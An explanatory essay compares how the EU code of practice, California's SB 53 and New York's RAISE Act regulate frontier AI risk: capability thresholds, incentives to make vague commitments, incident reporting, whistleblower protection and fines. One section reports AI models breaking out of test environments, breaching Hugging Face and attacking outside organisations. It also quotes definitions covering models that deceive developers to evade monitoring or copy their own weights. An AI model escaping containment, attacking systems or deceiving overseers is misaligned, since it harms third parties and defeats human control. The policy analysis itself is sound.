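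The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold itself, or for whether a model crossed it. If a developer disclosed that a model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, a terrorist might learn which model to try, but the disclosure would not explain how to build a weapon. Customers, rival developers and legislators would also learn something they have a strong interest in knowing.

The factories Tomar studied showed no clear benefit from private reporting, which may suggest that confidential reports about AI won't help much either. But the AI Office can question a developer about its report and investigate if the answers are poor, so the reports' usefulness depends largely on how many people the office has to read them and how well those people understand them.

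### An owner, a threshold, a budget and a decision

The EU code makes developers attach an owner, a threshold, a budget and a decision to the systemic risks they identify.

Under the code, an executive who runs the risky part of the business, such as the head of research, should be responsible for managing the risk. A second executive, who must not be in charge of research or products, monitors how well the company manages it. The board oversees both and checks that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

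The developer must then define measurable levels of capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one that its model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might set a level at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. It writes down in advance what safeguards it would need at that level, then tests the model, allowing a margin because tests can understate what a model can do. If the model has reached the level and the safeguards are too weak, the developer has to hold the model back, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

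California and New York require less.

| Must a large developer state ... | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for dangerous capabilities? | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, and for the four named risks it must be measurable |
| A probability of harm? | No | No | Yes, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough |
| A condition for holding a model back? | No | No | Yes, based on the developer's own criteria |

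The probability row is disappointing, given the problems with risk matrices, because one of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate is a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. That wording could hide a disagreement as large as NASA's over the space shuttle. The vagueness does less damage here than in ERM, because the decision to release depends mainly on what the model can do rather than on a score. However, a capability level doesn't measure how likely anyone is to die.

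The code also leaves developers to decide what "acceptable" means. They have to justify their answer to the AI Office, but the code sets no numerical pass mark like the 4% equity that American banks needed in 2009. Its introduction endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which is close to Huw Price's position, but that principle doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

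Regulators may have had little choice. The code repeatedly calls for developers to use "state-of-the-art" methods to test models and estimate risks. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind it. Seven months later, she and her colleagues wrote that frontier AI had a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". They found unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, from setting criteria and judging likelihood to deciding whether to deploy a model.

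They divide these problems by cause. Sometimes scientists do not know the answer, sometimes AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and sometimes everyone agrees on what to do but companies do it badly. A regulator can fix bad implementation with inspections and fines, but these cannot make a company use a method that nobody has invented. Until someone invents one, the state of the art may be whatever the largest developers do.

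### A reason to promise less

Both state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and allow fines if it does not. This partly solves Shavell's problem of a regulator who does not know which precautions to require, because the developer, which knows its own models best, writes the precautions and the state enforces them.

A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill, while another promises to consider test results carefully and take appropriate measures. If each then releases a model that scores 60%, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not, although the public faces the same danger from both.

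Vague commitments were already common in climate reports, and SB 53 could make vagueness the legally prudent choice. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk will not help much, because vague statements are seldom false. New York's wording may work better because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York's authority can also write further rules, so it could define how much detail is enough.

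Frameworks will probably also come to resemble one another, because both states list the same ten topics and ask developers to describe how they use their industry's best practices. As with the TCFD, some of this similarity would be useful. Identical thresholds might mean that developers had sensibly agreed on them, but copied sentences about how seriously the board takes safety would be boilerplate.

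A developer can also change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification, so it could apparently loosen a threshold, release the model, and publish its reasons weeks later. The EU code requires developers to record every change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval, but the public may see only a summary.

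Developers can fairly reply that thresholds should change as people learn more. A team may discover that a test it treated as a sign of danger measures only textbook knowledge, or that a new safeguard works better than expected. A framework that nobody updated, like OFHEO's mortgage model, would be more worrying than one that changed every few months.

Outsiders should therefore pay more attention to when a threshold changes, and in which direction, than to how often. If a developer's changes mostly loosen the rules, and mostly come just before a model that would have failed the old ones, its justifications deserve little trust. SB 53 makes this fairly easy to check because developers must publish every material change and the reason for it.

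### Agents that broke out of their tests

The first real test of the EU rules came within months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August, and in October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

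*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, so any penalty is not imminent.

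The Commission may not have the power to impose one, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, some lawyers disputed that the Act covers internal research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

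The lawyers' objection matters well beyond these two cases, because a model that escapes during a test can do as much damage as one that escapes after release, and it may have fewer safeguards. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's development. But the code explains how to comply with the Act and cannot extend it, so a court could decide that the Act does not cover a model before release, which may be when it is most dangerous.

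California has the opposite problem. SB 53 clearly covers a model's development and internal use, but its definition of a reportable incident would probably miss both breaches. It has four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
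- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three categories apply only after somebody has suffered harm. The deception category is the only one that can apply earlier, and it would cover these breaches only if the models had deceived their developers, not if they had only found a hole in the test environment. New York uses the same categories, with a shorter deadline.

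The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This explicitly includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers do not have to report near misses separately, but they may have to update their risk assessment after one.

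California's SB 53 clearly covers internal tests, which the EU's rules may not, but its definition of an incident is worse than the EU's and leaves out most of what goes wrong in those tests. A law that combined the EU code's incident list with SB 53's scope would have required developers to report both breaches.

The public can see little of California's incident record for the first year, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish anonymised annual totals starting in January 2027. New York's reports start a year later. Anonymity protects companies that report honestly, but it also prevents the comparison between competitors that seems to have made American factories cut their emissions. If there were 12 incidents in a year, the public couldn't tell from the totals whether one developer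 had caused all of them.

### Who would notice a violation

Neither state sends inspectors to developers' offices. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a little harsh, because developers must also publish their own assessments and say how much outsiders were involved, although nobody has to check whether the assessments are accurate.

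SB 53 gives whistleblowers reasonably strong protection. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

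However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped a requirement for outside audits and reduced the fines. New York did create a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers have to fund.

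The EU code relies more on outsiders. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they generally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators resemble mine inspectors more closely than anyone in the American laws does.

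The fines differ even more than the checks do. Based on the third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic, California's maximum fine per violation would equal about eight minutes of the company's sales, though a serious failure might involve many violations. At the same rate of sales, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

A one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion fine would justify the hypothetical developer's $200 million of extra testing to shareholders. In California, the developer would need to expect 200 maximum fines to justify the same spending. The state fines also apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under either law.

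Besides a small fine, a developer taken to court over a hidden safety test would face embarrassment, and a listed company might also face claims from its shareholders. California may have wanted mainly to make information public so that others could act on it. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but it works better for what developers publish than for what they send to the state in confidence.

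### Adopters and Congress

None of these duties applies to a company that only uses AI. A supermarket or bank that buys access to a model will not have trained one with 10²⁶ calculations, and it can keep using COSO's guidance without mentioning catastrophe. This limit is reasonable because a single adopter can do little about the danger.

Adopters could still use what developers now have to publish. A bank choosing between two models can read both developers' thresholds and see whether outsiders tested the models. Its staff can also report incidents, since California accepts reports from the public, and under the EU code developers should tell customers where to send them.

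Bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict. Congress could still replace the state laws with something weaker.
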